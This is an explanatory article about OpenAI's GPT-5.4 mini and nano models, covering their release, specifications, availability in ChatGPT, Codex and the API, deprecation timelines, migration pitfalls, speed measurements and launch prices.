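# GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's small models of March 2026

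## The release and the terms needed to follow it

GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano are two small language models from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue and answer text. Recent ones also write software, interpret images and operate other programs. OpenAI released the pair on 17 March 2026, twelve days after the full-size GPT-5.4, and described them as its "most capable small models yet". It made mini available to users of ChatGPT, users of the coding tool Codex and outside developers, and nano only to developers. OpenAI has since released newer models for fast or cheap work. Its *Changelog*, a dated list of changes for developers, has entries for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

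OpenAI presented mini as a model for coding, for computer use (the model looks at screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes) and for work as a subagent, a model instance that a larger model gives a narrow part of a task. It recommended nano for classification, data extraction, ranking and the simpler supporting tasks in coding. For example, an online shop might use nano to sort incoming messages into complaints and orders, extract the order number from each, and rank them by urgency. In most of these uses of mini and nano, either a person is waiting for the result or there are millions of requests, and OpenAI argued that the best model for such cases is often not the largest one.

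### Tokens, reasoning and benchmarks

Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In English, a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are about 75 words, according to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. "Red", "red" and "red" with a space in front of it can all be different tokens. Pictures are also turned into tokens. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison had nano describe a photograph of a museum gallery (*GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*, 2026). The photograph and a two-word instruction came to 2,751 input tokens, and the description of about ninety words came to 112 output tokens.

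The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle at once. It has to hold the instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation and the model's own answer. Mini and nano each have a window of 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 English words, so a developer with an archive of half a million words must split it into parts or summarise some of it first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) divides the same total for the earlier GPT-5 models into at most 272,000 tokens of input and at most 128,000 of output. Mini and nano have the same total and output limits, so their input limit is probably also 272,000 tokens.

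Both are reasoning models, meaning they work through a problem in writing before they answer. The developer does not see the tokens used for this, called reasoning tokens, but they take up room in the context window and OpenAI bills them as output. In a sample response in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a 75-token prompt led to 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens and 162, about a seventh, were the visible answer. If a developer sets the output cap too low, the model can reach it before writing any visible answer, and the developer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI advises people who are new to reasoning models to keep at least 25,000 tokens free.

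The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons. GPT-5.4, mini and nano each have five levels: none, low, medium, high and xhigh. Willison had Codex ask all three models to draw a pelican on a bicycle at every level, and of the fifteen drawings he liked the one from GPT-5.4 at xhigh best. More effort did not always help. According to the caption to the grid of drawings, which another company's model wrote, nano drew a round white bird pedalling at low effort and a strange bird above bowling balls at medium. One drawing per setting is too few to measure the effect of effort, but OpenAI also advises developers to use xhigh only where their tests show a clear benefit.

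An API, or application programming interface, lets a developer's own program use a model. The program sends a request containing the model's name, a reasoning effort and a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", and receives text and a count of the tokens used. High-volume work goes through the API because nobody has to type anything into a chat window. The name in the request can be the general one, gpt-5.4-mini, or that of a snapshot, gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, which fixes the version so that the model's behaviour stays the same over time.

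A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, used to compare models. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a bug, and must write a change that fixes it. In August 2025 OpenAI reported scores of 74.9% for the full-size GPT-5, 71.0% for GPT-5 mini and 54.7% for GPT-5 nano. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they did not run reliably on its computers, so the scores depend partly on the tester's choices.

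Effort is another such choice. OpenAI reported nearly all its launch scores for GPT-5.4, mini and nano at xhigh effort, but its reasoning guide lists classification, the first job OpenAI recommends for nano, among the typical uses for an effort of none. A company that uses nano to sort messages will therefore often run it at a much lower effort than the one used for the published scores.

### Why one model comes in several sizes

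The size of a language model is the number of its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A computer running the model does arithmetic with those values for every token it produces, so a larger model generally needs more computing per token. According to OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, another guide for developers, model size is the main factor in how fast a model processes tokens, and smaller models usually run faster and cost less.

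Whether the extra computing is worth paying for depends on the task. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service bot that rewrites the customer's last message as a self-contained question, decides whether it needs to look anything up, and then writes a reply. OpenAI moves the first two steps to a small model because they are narrow and easy to specify, and keeps the large model for the reply, which is open-ended. The example is old and uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the reasoning still applies. OpenAI's *Model selection* proposes swapping in the smaller model and checking whether accuracy holds.

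If accuracy drops, the latency guide suggests writing a longer, more detailed prompt, adding more worked examples to it, or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for mini or nano, so their customers have only the first two options. This is a limitation for nano in particular, because fine-tuning a small model tends to work well for narrow, repetitive tasks like classification.

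### From GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.4 mini

The direct predecessors of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano are GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI said the three sizes let developers trade performance against cost and latency, the time a user waits. In the system card for GPT-5, the document that reports its safety tests, OpenAI listed the reasoning model o4-mini as the predecessor of GPT-5 mini, and GPT-4.1 nano as the predecessor of GPT-5 nano. Both earlier models came out in April 2025.

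The next replacement took more than seven months. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but no general-purpose mini or nano version of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. OpenAI did release more specialised small models in this period, for live speech, audio and image generation in October 2025 and for coding, with GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, in November. Neowin's launch-day news report, *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.4 mini and nano*, therefore overstates the gap when it says that OpenAI released no smaller models.

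Meanwhile, Google launched Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December 2025. *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (Kilpatrick, 2025) put its cost to developers at less than a quarter of the larger Gemini 3 Pro's. Neowin's reporter thought that OpenAI's gap had let Google take advantage of this part of the market. By March 2026 Google also had the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison included both in his price comparison on the day GPT-5.4 mini and nano launched.

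GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano cost more per token than GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, so switching is not the simple upgrade that the names suggest to customers. OpenAI called the new nano a significant improvement on the old one, but its launch tables include only GPT-5 mini for comparison, not GPT-5 nano. The tables show GPT-5 mini's results at high reasoning effort, its maximum, and the new models' results at xhigh.

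### Specifications

Mini and nano share their main specifications. According to OpenAI's reference pages, *GPT-5.4 mini* and *GPT-5.4 nano*, both models accept text and images and return text, and neither handles audio or video. Each has a 400,000-token context window and can output up to 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words if the model used none of them for reasoning.

Their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data end, is 31 August 2025. The data do not cover the release of Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, which came out that December. For later events, the models depend on what the user supplies or on web search, which both can use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, gave the same cutoff for the full-size model. Its context window is 1 million tokens, two and a half times as large as theirs.

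Mini and nano differ more in their tools than in their limits. Mini can operate a computer through screenshots. It also supports tool search, which lets the model look up tools as it needs them, so the developer doesn't have to describe them all in the prompt. Nano supports neither, so a developer who wants a cheap model to click through a web form has to choose mini. Both models support compaction, which shrinks the earlier part of a long exchange so that work can continue within the context window.

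### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published either model's number of parameters, its architecture (the internal design) or how it was trained. On size, OpenAI has said only that GPT-5.4 is the larger model and that nano is the smallest version of it. The word "version" leaves open whether OpenAI derived the small models from the large one or trained them separately on similar data.

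OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has a section on data and training, but it describes only the full-size model, and in general terms. The data came from the public internet, partners, users, and human trainers. OpenAI filtered the data for quality and personal information, then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens what worked. On the day OpenAI released the small models, it added an appendix about mini. The appendix gives little information about training beyond stating that mini received OpenAI's "full safety training", and it does not cover nano.

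Distillation is a common way to make a small model. Developers train the small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a lower running cost.

OpenAI has not said whether it made mini or nano by distillation. Mini's reference page lists distillation as a supported feature for customers, which is not evidence of how mini itself was made. In July 2026 OpenAI described a different small model, the voice model GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, as distilled, but its changelog entry for GPT-5.4 mini and nano does not describe them that way. It would be unsurprising if both were distilled, but that is only a guess.

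Outsiders also can't work out the models' sizes from their speed or price. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers by improving the systems that serve it, without changing the model. In July it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, three weeks after releasing it.

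## Where the models were offered and when they are withdrawn

Almost nine months after their launch, GPT-5.4 mini and nano are available mainly through the API. Newer models have replaced mini in ChatGPT, and on 31 August 2026 OpenAI withdrew it from Codex for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. OpenAI will shut down nano in the API on 1 April 2027. As of 18 November 2026, it had not set an API shutdown date for mini.

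### ChatGPT

In March 2026 ChatGPT answered ordinary questions with the fast GPT-5.3 Instant, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano Models*, a launch-day news report. GPT-5.4 mini was for questions that needed more reasoning. Users on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, reached it by choosing "Thinking" in the + menu by the message box. The model picker did not show the name GPT-5.4 mini, so many of these users probably didn't know which model had answered them.

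Subscribers to the more expensive plans, such as Plus and Pro, already had the full-size model, called GPT-5.4 Thinking, and got mini only as a fallback after reaching their limit for it. On 18 March, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that Enterprise customers could also make mini the default for Auto routing, in which ChatGPT chooses a model for each request. In the same entry, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would remove GPT-5 Thinking mini, an older small model that users could select by name. GPT-5.4 mini was a better model, but paying users could not select it themselves.

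The fallback starts when a user reaches the limit on messages to the larger model within a set period. ChatGPT then sends further messages in the same chat to the smaller model until the period ends. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a June 2026 help page about a later model, listed a limit of 160 messages every three hours for Plus and Go users, after which their chats switched to a mini version until the limit reset.

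The limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking was much harder to reach. PAS7 Studio, a software company that summarised OpenAI's help pages on its blog, put it at 3,000 messages a week for Plus and Business users, or about 430 a day. Few people send that many, so most Plus subscribers probably never used mini this way.

For those who did, the conversation stayed open and the model still reasoned before it answered, but they could notice that its answers were more likely to be wrong on hard tasks. They also could not choose mini for easy questions early in the week to save their GPT-5.4 messages for later.

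The news site The Decoder reported in March that many users had found ChatGPT's automatic routing between models opaque and suspected OpenAI of quietly sending expensive requests to cheaper models. The fallback is easier to predict than routing because it depends on a message count, not on ChatGPT's assessment of each request.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced when GPT-5.4 mini left ordinary chats. Its model notes record mini's arrival in ChatGPT but not its removal. By June, GPT-5.5 was the default for all logged-in users, and OpenAI's help page did not give the exact name of the mini version behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in early December, does not mention GPT-5.4 mini either.

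According to that page, Free and Go users now get GPT-5.6 Luna for both everyday chats and harder questions, but this is probably out of date. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained*, which cites OpenAI's release notes of 7 October, lists GPT-6 Luna for these users. On 29 October, OpenAI also announced an update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT that covered Free and Go users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements.

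### Codex

OpenAI offered mini in every form of Codex: the desktop app, the command-line tool, the code editor extension and the web version. Mini used less of a subscriber's allowance than GPT-5.4 did, and GPT-5.4 could pass parts of a task to mini.

Most people sign in to Codex with their ChatGPT account, and their use counts against their plan. The rest sign in with an API key, a secret code that identifies an API customer, and pay for each token. The withdrawal in August affected only people who signed in with ChatGPT.

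Some news reports, however, could easily give readers the impression that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were leaving ChatGPT itself. On 1 August, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (East Money) reported in *OpenAI：GPT-5.4和GPT-5.4mini将从8月31日起不再向登录ChatGPT的用户提供* (2026) that from 31 August both models would no longer be available to users logged in to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's own notice, dated 31 July, was narrower than the news report, which had left out the words "in Codex". The notice appears under the heading "Codex" in *Белешке о издању*, the Serbian edition of OpenAI's release notes. Its title, in English, is "GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini retire from Codex on August 31". The change applies only to Codex users signed in with ChatGPT. Both models stayed in the API and in Codex sessions that use an API key.

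OpenAI recommended that Codex users replace GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna. This was a small change for people who chose a model by hand, but more work for teams that had written the name gpt-5.4-mini into configuration files, custom agents or scheduled tasks. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.4 Retires from Codex on 31 August*, warned that such setups could break silently after the cutoff. For example, a nightly code review task might stop producing reviews, and nobody would notice until they looked for one.

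OpenAI gave Codex users one month's notice, which is at the short end for its subscription products. In May 2026 it gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3. OpenAI also plans to remove one replacement, GPT-5.6 Terra, from Codex on 23 December, less than five months after recommending it to GPT-5.4 users, while GPT-5.6 Luna stays.

### Tools and limits in the API

In the API, a developer can give a model access to tools that OpenAI has built, such as web search. OpenAI supports ten of these with mini, but only the first eight in the table with nano.

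| Tool | What the model can do with it | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Look up current information online | Yes | Yes |
| File search | Find passages in documents that the developer has uploaded | Yes | Yes |
| Image generation | Have a separate image model make a picture | Yes | Yes |
| Code interpreter | Write and run Python code in a closed environment | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted shell | Run commands on a computer that OpenAI provides | Yes | Yes |
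| Apply patch | Propose edits to files in a structured form | Yes | Yes |
| Skills | Load packaged instructions for a particular kind of job | Yes | Yes |
| MCP | Use outside services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol | Yes | Yes |
| Computer use | Operate software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes | Yes | No |
| Tool search | Look up tools when it needs them | Yes | No |

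These tools work through the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two main formats for sending requests (the older is Chat Completions). Both models also support function calling, in which the model outputs an instruction for the developer's own program to carry out, such as looking up an order number in a shop's database.

API customers need a paid account for either model, and OpenAI limits how much they can send per minute. The limits rise as a customer spends more. At the lowest paid level, customers can send 500 requests a minute to each model, with up to 500,000 tokens a minute for mini but only 200,000 for nano. Customers at that level whose nano requests average more than 400 tokens will reach the token limit before the request limit. At the highest level, the limits for each model are 30,000 requests and 180 million tokens a minute.

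### Aliases and snapshots

A model's short name in the API, such as gpt-5.4-mini, is an alias that points to a dated snapshot. If OpenAI released a newer snapshot of mini, it could redirect the alias to it. Programs that use the short name would then get the new version without a code change, while those that use the dated name would stay on the old one. So far the choice of name has made no difference, because OpenAI lists only one snapshot of each model.

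Using the alias does not protect a program from a shutdown. OpenAI had announced the end of the snapshot gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and in June 2026 a developer asked on OpenAI's forum whether the alias, gpt-5-mini, would keep working. Another user replied in the thread, *Clarification needed*, that the alias only points to the dated model. OpenAI's later lists confirm this for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, giving each alias the same shutdown date as its snapshot.

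The same confusion came up with nano. When OpenAI announced nano's shutdown in October, its list contained only the short name, according to Digital Matters' *The Next OpenAI API Shutoff* (2026), a guide for web agencies. Nano's page already marked the dated snapshot as deprecated, and by 18 November the list included both names.

### Deprecation and the six-month rule

A model in OpenAI's API is active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works, but OpenAI has announced plans to retire it. After the shutdown date, the model no longer accepts requests, although some customers may be able to keep using it by buying dedicated capacity.

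In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as versions made for Codex. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal compliance. It emails customers who are actively using a deprecated model, and a developer's program can also check for a shutdown date automatically.

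OpenAI deprecated nano on 1 October 2026, little more than six months after its release, and will shut it down on 1 April 2027, after exactly the minimum notice period. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

Mini was not on OpenAI's online list of deprecated models on 18 November. Releasebot's collection of the company's model announcements up to 24 November also contains no notice of mini's retirement from the API. If OpenAI treats mini as a generally available model, as it did nano, the six-month rule keeps mini running until at least 18 May 2027, barring a safety or compliance problem.

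Some customers had only just moved to GPT-5.4 nano when OpenAI deprecated it. Fine-tuned versions of the older GPT-4.1 nano were due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and in August OpenAI was still recommending GPT-5.4 nano as the new base model for them. Customers who followed this advice and switched on the last day could use the new model for only a little over five months. They also could not fine-tune it, so they had to put whatever the old model had learned from their examples into the prompt.

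### The changing replacement for GPT-5 mini

OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on 11 December. The date has not changed, but OpenAI has changed its recommended replacements twice as it released newer models.

| OpenAI's list as of | Replacement for GPT-5 mini | Replacement for GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
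| November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Luna |

Developers who acted on the June list by moving from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.4 mini can stay there for now, but those who moved from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4 nano have to move again by April.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, so a developer who had waited to move straight from GPT-5 mini to the newest recommended model had at most 46 days to test it. These developers can still move to GPT-5.4 mini, and the six-month rule gives them some time on it, but they would probably have to migrate again in 2027.

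The developer who started the forum thread objected instead to the price. Their company used GPT-5 mini to classify large volumes of text, and GPT-5.4 mini cost more. The developer asked whether OpenAI would recommend something in the old price range. OpenAI's later recommendation, GPT-6.1 Terra, did not help because its list price is higher than that of GPT-5.4 mini.

OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5.4 mini depends on the product, and OpenAI does not explain why. For Codex, it recommended GPT-5.6 Luna. For the API, *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's instructions for coding agents that update a developer's software, gives Terra as the starting point for programs that use a mini model and Luna for those that use a nano model. Developers who use mini in both Codex and the API should probably test both successors.

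### What a developer has to test again

OpenAI's instructions warn developers against changing only the model's name in their programs. Some of the differences between the old and new models are in settings that a developer may never have changed.

The most important one is reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 mini and nano default to "none", as OpenAI's reference page for mini and its upgrade instructions show. GPT-5.6 models default to "medium", and so does GPT-6.1 Terra, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Digital Matters gives the same default for GPT-6 Luna, nano's replacement.

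If an online shop uses nano to sort messages into complaints and orders, and its program never sets a reasoning effort, nano returns each label without reasoning first. After a switch to GPT-6 Luna, the same request produces reasoning tokens before the label, so the shop waits longer and pays for more output. If the shop has also capped the output at a few tokens, which is sensible for a one-word answer, it may get no label. It can avoid this by setting the effort to none, which both GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra support.

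Someone moving from GPT-5 mini may need to change the effort level, because GPT-5 models have a level called minimal that the newer models lack. OpenAI suggests starting at low instead and comparing the results.

Function calling can also fail after a switch. GPT-6.1 Terra supports tools only through the Responses API, so a developer still using Chat Completions has to rewrite the part of the program that uses them. GPT-6 Luna accepts function calls through Chat Completions only when the effort is set to none. If the shop's program looks up orders through Chat Completions and leaves the effort unset, those function calls are unsupported because the new default is medium.

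When developers use GPT-6 models at any effort level above "none", they have to remove request settings that control how random the model's wording is, such as temperature.

Moving to GPT-5.6 can change costs even if the answers stay the same. OpenAI charges less for the beginning of a prompt if it has recently processed the same text, a feature called prompt caching. From GPT-5.6 on, the system decides differently where the reusable part ends, so a program that sends the same long instructions before each new customer message can lose the discount. Storing text for reuse also costs more than ordinary input, so a program that often stores text but rarely reuses it can cost more to run. Images may also use more tokens, because GPT-5.6 can keep them at their original size unless the developer asks for less detail.

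Before testing any of this, a company has to know where it uses the old model. According to Digital Matters, nano often does work that nobody watches, such as scoring form submissions for spam or writing image descriptions for blind users. Searching the company's own code can miss a website plugin that selected nano automatically, so Digital Matters recommends also checking OpenAI's usage data, which can show requests by model and by API key.

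OpenAI recommends changing one thing at a time when comparing the old and new models. The developer runs a representative set of tasks on the old model, then runs the same tasks on the new one with the same prompt and reasoning effort. The developer next tries the new model at one effort level lower, and only then changes the prompt, and only as needed to fix failures found in the tests. Programs that ran mini or nano at the default effort have no lower level to try, so the main question for them is whether the new model does the job equally well without reasoning. OpenAI suggests measuring the cost per successful task as well as the cost per token, since a cheap answer that a person has to correct may not save any money.

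## How fast the models run

In a developer's test on launch day, GPT-5.4 mini wrote text about three times as fast as GPT-5 mini. Users also have to wait for the model to start, and some of what it writes is reasoning they never see, so they don't necessarily get their answers in a third of the time.

### Measures of speed

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the response. It includes the trip over the network, any queue for OpenAI's computers and the time the model needs to process the prompt, so long prompts usually make it longer. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that arrive after that. Together they give the approximate time to a finished answer:

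total time = time to first token + tokens written ÷ tokens per second

If the first token comes after 1 second and the model then writes 300 tokens at 150 per second, the answer is complete after about 3 seconds.

Because OpenAI hides reasoning tokens, testers often report the time to the first answer token, which includes all the reasoning. Suppose a model starts generating tokens after 1 second, runs at 100 tokens per second, and produces 1,000 reasoning tokens followed by a 200-token answer. The first answer token arrives after 11 seconds and the last after 13. The total response time is therefore the 11 seconds plus only the 2 seconds for the answer, because the 11 seconds already include the reasoning.

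This also complicates comparisons between companies. For models that show their reasoning, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard*, a set of speed tests by a company that evaluates language models, measures the time until the first reasoning token. Such a model can seem much quicker to start than one of OpenAI's, even if their answers arrive at the same time.

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps with tools, sending a new request after each step. Its total time is the time for all its requests plus the time its tools take to run. Suppose a coding agent makes five requests, and for each one it waits 1 second for the first token, writes 400 tokens and then runs software tests for 20 seconds. It finishes in about 140 seconds at 57 tokens per second and in about 116 seconds at 185. The faster model writes more than three times as quickly but saves only 17%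 of the time, because the tests take 100 seconds either way.

### OpenAI's claim and its latency chart

OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, that mini runs more than twice as fast as GPT-5 mini. It did not say whether it meant output speed or the time to finish a task, and it gave no time to first token for any model. It gave no figure for nano's speed.

The announcement included a chart that compares coding results with latency. OpenAI estimated the latency by simulating offline how the models behave in normal use by customers, rather than timing live requests. The estimate counts the input tokens, the tokens the model writes and the time its tools spend running code, so it covers roughly the same parts as the formula for agents.

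Simulating latency keeps heavy traffic on OpenAI's servers from distorting the comparison. Customers still wait longer when traffic is heavy, though, and OpenAI warned that real latency "may vary substantially" and depends on many factors that the simulation leaves out.

OpenAI's chart shows each model's accuracy and waiting time at several levels of reasoning effort, from low to xhigh. It leaves out "none", the API default for mini and nano, so it has no estimate for developers who keep the default.

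OpenAI concluded that mini approaches GPT-5.4's pass rates while running much faster. But in the Hacker News thread *GPT‑5.4 Mini and Nano* (2026), a user called cbg0 read the chart as showing that mini at high effort and GPT-5.4 at low effort were about equally accurate and cost about the same, while mini took 254 seconds and GPT-5.4 took 171. GPT-5.4 probably needed much less reasoning to reach that accuracy. Mini may well be faster at the same effort, but a developer who needs a certain accuracy has reason to also time GPT-5.4 at low effort.

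### Outside measurements

Another user in the thread, Tiberium, measured output speed through the API on launch day. Mini averaged 180 to 190 tokens per second and nano about 200, compared with 55 to 60 for GPT-5 mini and 120 to 130 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Tiberium ran the models with reasoning off or at its minimum, where those settings were available, and cautioned that servers are usually less busy on a release day.

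By these figures, mini ran at about 3.2 times the speed of GPT-5 mini, well above OpenAI's claim. For customers already paying double for OpenAI's priority service, it was only about 1.6 times as fast, because that service raised GPT-5 mini to 115 to 120 tokens per second but did not speed up the new mini. Nano was only about 8% faster than mini, so speed alone is a weak reason to choose it.

A third user, powera, found mini only about 30% faster than GPT-5 mini on a set of simple questions. A few of the calls took 15 seconds, which can distort an average. Short answers could also explain the small gain, because a higher output speed saves little time when a model writes only a few words.

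Artificial Analysis later measured nano at 165 to 169 tokens per second, somewhat below the launch-day figure. GPT-5 mini became faster. Artificial Analysis measured it at 73.8 tokens per second on 27 March, according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5 mini (minimal)*, and Artificial Analysis' later page *GPT-5 mini (Minimal) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives 96.7. At its launch-day speed of about 185, GPT-5.4 mini would be 2.5 times as fast as GPT-5 mini was in March, but only 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5 mini was later. OpenAI's "more than 2x" was a fair description at launch, but the ratio changes as the models' speeds change.

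The table below compares other models using Artificial Analysis' measurements, with reasoning off or, for the GPT-5 models, set to "minimal". The figures for the full-size model come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.4*, those for GPT-5 nano from Dataconomy's *GPT-5 nano (minimal)*, and those for the two newest models from an early November edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. The last column shows the formula's result for a 500-token answer.

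| Model | Tokens per second | Seconds to first token | Seconds for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 0.62 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 nano, March | 151 | 0.97 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 110 | 0.85 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, later figure | 97 | 1.10 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 85 | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, March | 74 | 1.19 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 1.58 | 8.8 |

GPT-5.4 nano starts responding sooner than GPT-5 nano but generates text only about 9% faster, a much smaller gain than GPT-5.4 mini made over GPT-5 mini. It is also faster than GPT-6 Luna, its recommended replacement. The measurements come from different months, so server load may explain part of that difference, but a company that chose nano for its speed has reason to test Luna's speed before switching.

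In March, GPT-5 mini was barely faster than the full-size GPT-5.4 in this table. That fits a complaint from the user dmix in the Hacker News thread that their chat program had seemed much slower with GPT-5 mini than with OpenAI's main model, although everything they had read implied it would be faster.

Newer figures from Artificial Analysis are not comparable with those in the table. Its page *GPT-5 mini (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from the autumn, defines output speed as the output tokens divided by the whole request time, including the wait for the first token. By that definition, nano's speed on a 500-token answer would be 137 tokens per second instead of 165.

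CVS Health, an American healthcare company, tested how quickly models finish tasks by having them answer 500 questions about the contents of databases. According to CVS Health's *GPT-5.4 Mini*, mini was the fastest model tested, averaging 3.6 seconds per question and finishing the whole set in 29.8 minutes. It was nearly twice as fast as GPT-5.4 and 5.6 times as fast as Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

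### How longer reasoning cancels the gain

At Tiberium's speeds, GPT-5 mini takes about 35 seconds to write 2,000 tokens (at 57 per second), and GPT-5.4 mini takes about 11 seconds (at 185). If GPT-5.4 mini reasons for longer and writes 6,000 tokens, it takes 32 seconds, almost as long as GPT-5 mini takes to write 2,000. The two models take the same time when GPT-5.4 mini writes about 3.2 times as many tokens. This can matter in practice, since GPT-5.4 mini used far more tokens than competing models in Artificial Analysis' tests, according to AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 nano leads AI cost-performance race*.

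Reasoning effort hardly changes how fast a model writes, but it can greatly lengthen the wait before the answer starts. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.4 at between 62 and 74 tokens per second at all the settings it tested. The first answer token came after 1.58 seconds without reasoning, 3.90 seconds at low effort and 80.03 seconds at xhigh. If the model reasoned at its measured speed of 74 tokens per second, it generated about 5,800 hidden tokens in the extra 78 seconds at xhigh.

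Higher reasoning effort also delays answers from small models. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 nano (medium)* shows that GPT-5 nano started its answer after 0.97 seconds at minimal effort and 41.01 seconds at medium, although its output speed was slightly higher at medium. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a 500-token answer took 6.9 seconds without reasoning, 9.8 at medium effort, 73 at xhigh and 294 at max. A developer can therefore easily lose more time by setting the effort too high than they gain by choosing a faster model.

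A user called widdershins runs a tour guide app that summarises Wikipedia articles about nearby places. With GPT-5 mini, the summary of a long article took about 15 seconds to start appearing. After the switch to what was presumably GPT-5.4 mini, it took 2 to 3 seconds. Most of the 15 seconds was probably reasoning, because GPT-5 mini can start in little more than a second at minimal reasoning effort. If the app never set an effort, the new model's default of "none" removed that reasoning, which may have shortened the wait more than the higher output speed did.

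### Voice applications and short answers

Several developers in the thread objected to comparisons based on tokens per second. The strongest complaint came from Rapzid, who builds voice agents and wrote that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, by then almost a year old, still seemed the best choice for quick responses to more complex requests. Rapzid said the new models took too long to produce a first token, compared with the "400-600" (presumably milliseconds) Rapzid was used to. OpenAI did not publish a time-to-first-token figure, which would have made this claim easy to check.

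Output speed matters less in a spoken conversation. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens per second, and even GPT-5 mini, at 57 tokens per second, writes far faster than a synthetic voice can read aloud. Increasing that to 185 tokens per second makes little difference once the voice has started. Callers notice the silence before it starts, which depends mostly on the time to first token.

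It is less clear whether the older models really start sooner. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4.1 mini* lists that model's time to first answer token as 2.05 seconds, more than three times nano's 0.62. Those tests normally use a 10,000-token prompt, so a voice agent with a short prompt may get quite different results. Another voice developer in the thread, ilaksh, was satisfied with the new small models' speed but said they did not follow instructions well enough.

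Programs that read a lot and write little also benefit less from faster output. One user, JLO64, has a program that generates at most 100 tokens per request, and the people using it spend most of their wait on prompt processing. At the launch-day speeds, moving from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.4 mini cuts the time to write 100 tokens from 1.8 seconds to 0.5, but this doesn't shorten the time spent on the prompt. JLO64 had already moved to Anthropic's API because OpenAI's earlier models were slow at processing prompts.

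OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page now recommends GPT-6.1 Terra for most new work that needs low latency. In the early November measurements, Terra took 0.99 seconds to produce its first answer token without reasoning and 4.12 seconds at medium effort, its default. A voice developer who moves to Terra without changing that setting would make callers wait about four seconds before each reply.

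## Price per token and cost per task

At launch, GPT-5.4 mini cost 30% as much per token as GPT-5.4, and nano about 8%. Both cost two to four times as much as the small models they replaced. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so a small model that reasons for long enough can cost more than a large one that doesn't reason.

### Launch prices

OpenAI charges more for output than for input. Cached input, which is prompt text it has recently processed, costs a tenth of the normal input price. The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens in March 2026. Prices for rival models come from Willison and from Tiberium's post in the Hacker News thread. Neither lists cached prices for those models.

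| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $0.075 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | $0.02 |
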